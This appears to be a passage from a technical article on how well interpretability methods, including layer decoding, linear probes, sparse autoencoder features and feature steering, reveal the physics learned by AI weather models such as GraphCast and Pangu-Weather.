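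If each layer advanced the weather by a fraction of the time step, as a solver does, the maps from the middle layers should show the atmosphere a few hours ahead instead of at the end of the step. This method can't detect that because the researchers fitted each conversion to reproduce the final hidden state, so every layer yields the best estimate of the atmosphere at the end of the step. Estimates from incomplete information are also smooth, so maps from the early layers would show mostly large-scale features in any network. The progression from large to small scales gives information about what each layer adds, but it would look much the same in an emulator that interpolates.

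### Correct updates in unfamiliar terms

A network can also predict a flow exactly without representing the terms of the governing equation. For advection at a constant speed $c$, $\partial_tu+c\,\partial_xu=0$, it can advance any starting state exactly by copying to each point the value a distance $c\,\Delta t$ upstream. This calculation never computes the slope $\partial_xu$, so a search for the equation's only spatial term could find nothing even in a network that has learned the exact flow map.

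It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a network has learned friction because a linear probe finds it. The three-point formula for friction is a weighted sum of neighbouring values, so a linear probe can recover friction from any layer that still holds those values, even before training.

The features also vary from one autoencoder to another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting weights. The feature that best located cyclones differed each time, with a score between 0.35 and 0.51. In every case, the information about a storm's position, strength and pressure pattern was spread across several features. Patil and colleagues found that the directions from two autoencoders matched barely better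 than random directions, although the maps of activity were similar. Failing to find a feature for a given term is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks that term.

Steering with matched controls avoids most of these problems, but unlike a change to the input, a change to a feature has no definite physical size. When Hakim and Masanam heated the tropics in Pangu-Weather, theory predicted a response to that amount of heating. Doubling a convection feature doesn't correspond to any particular amount of heating, so the equations predict that the storm should deepen, which it does, but not by how much.
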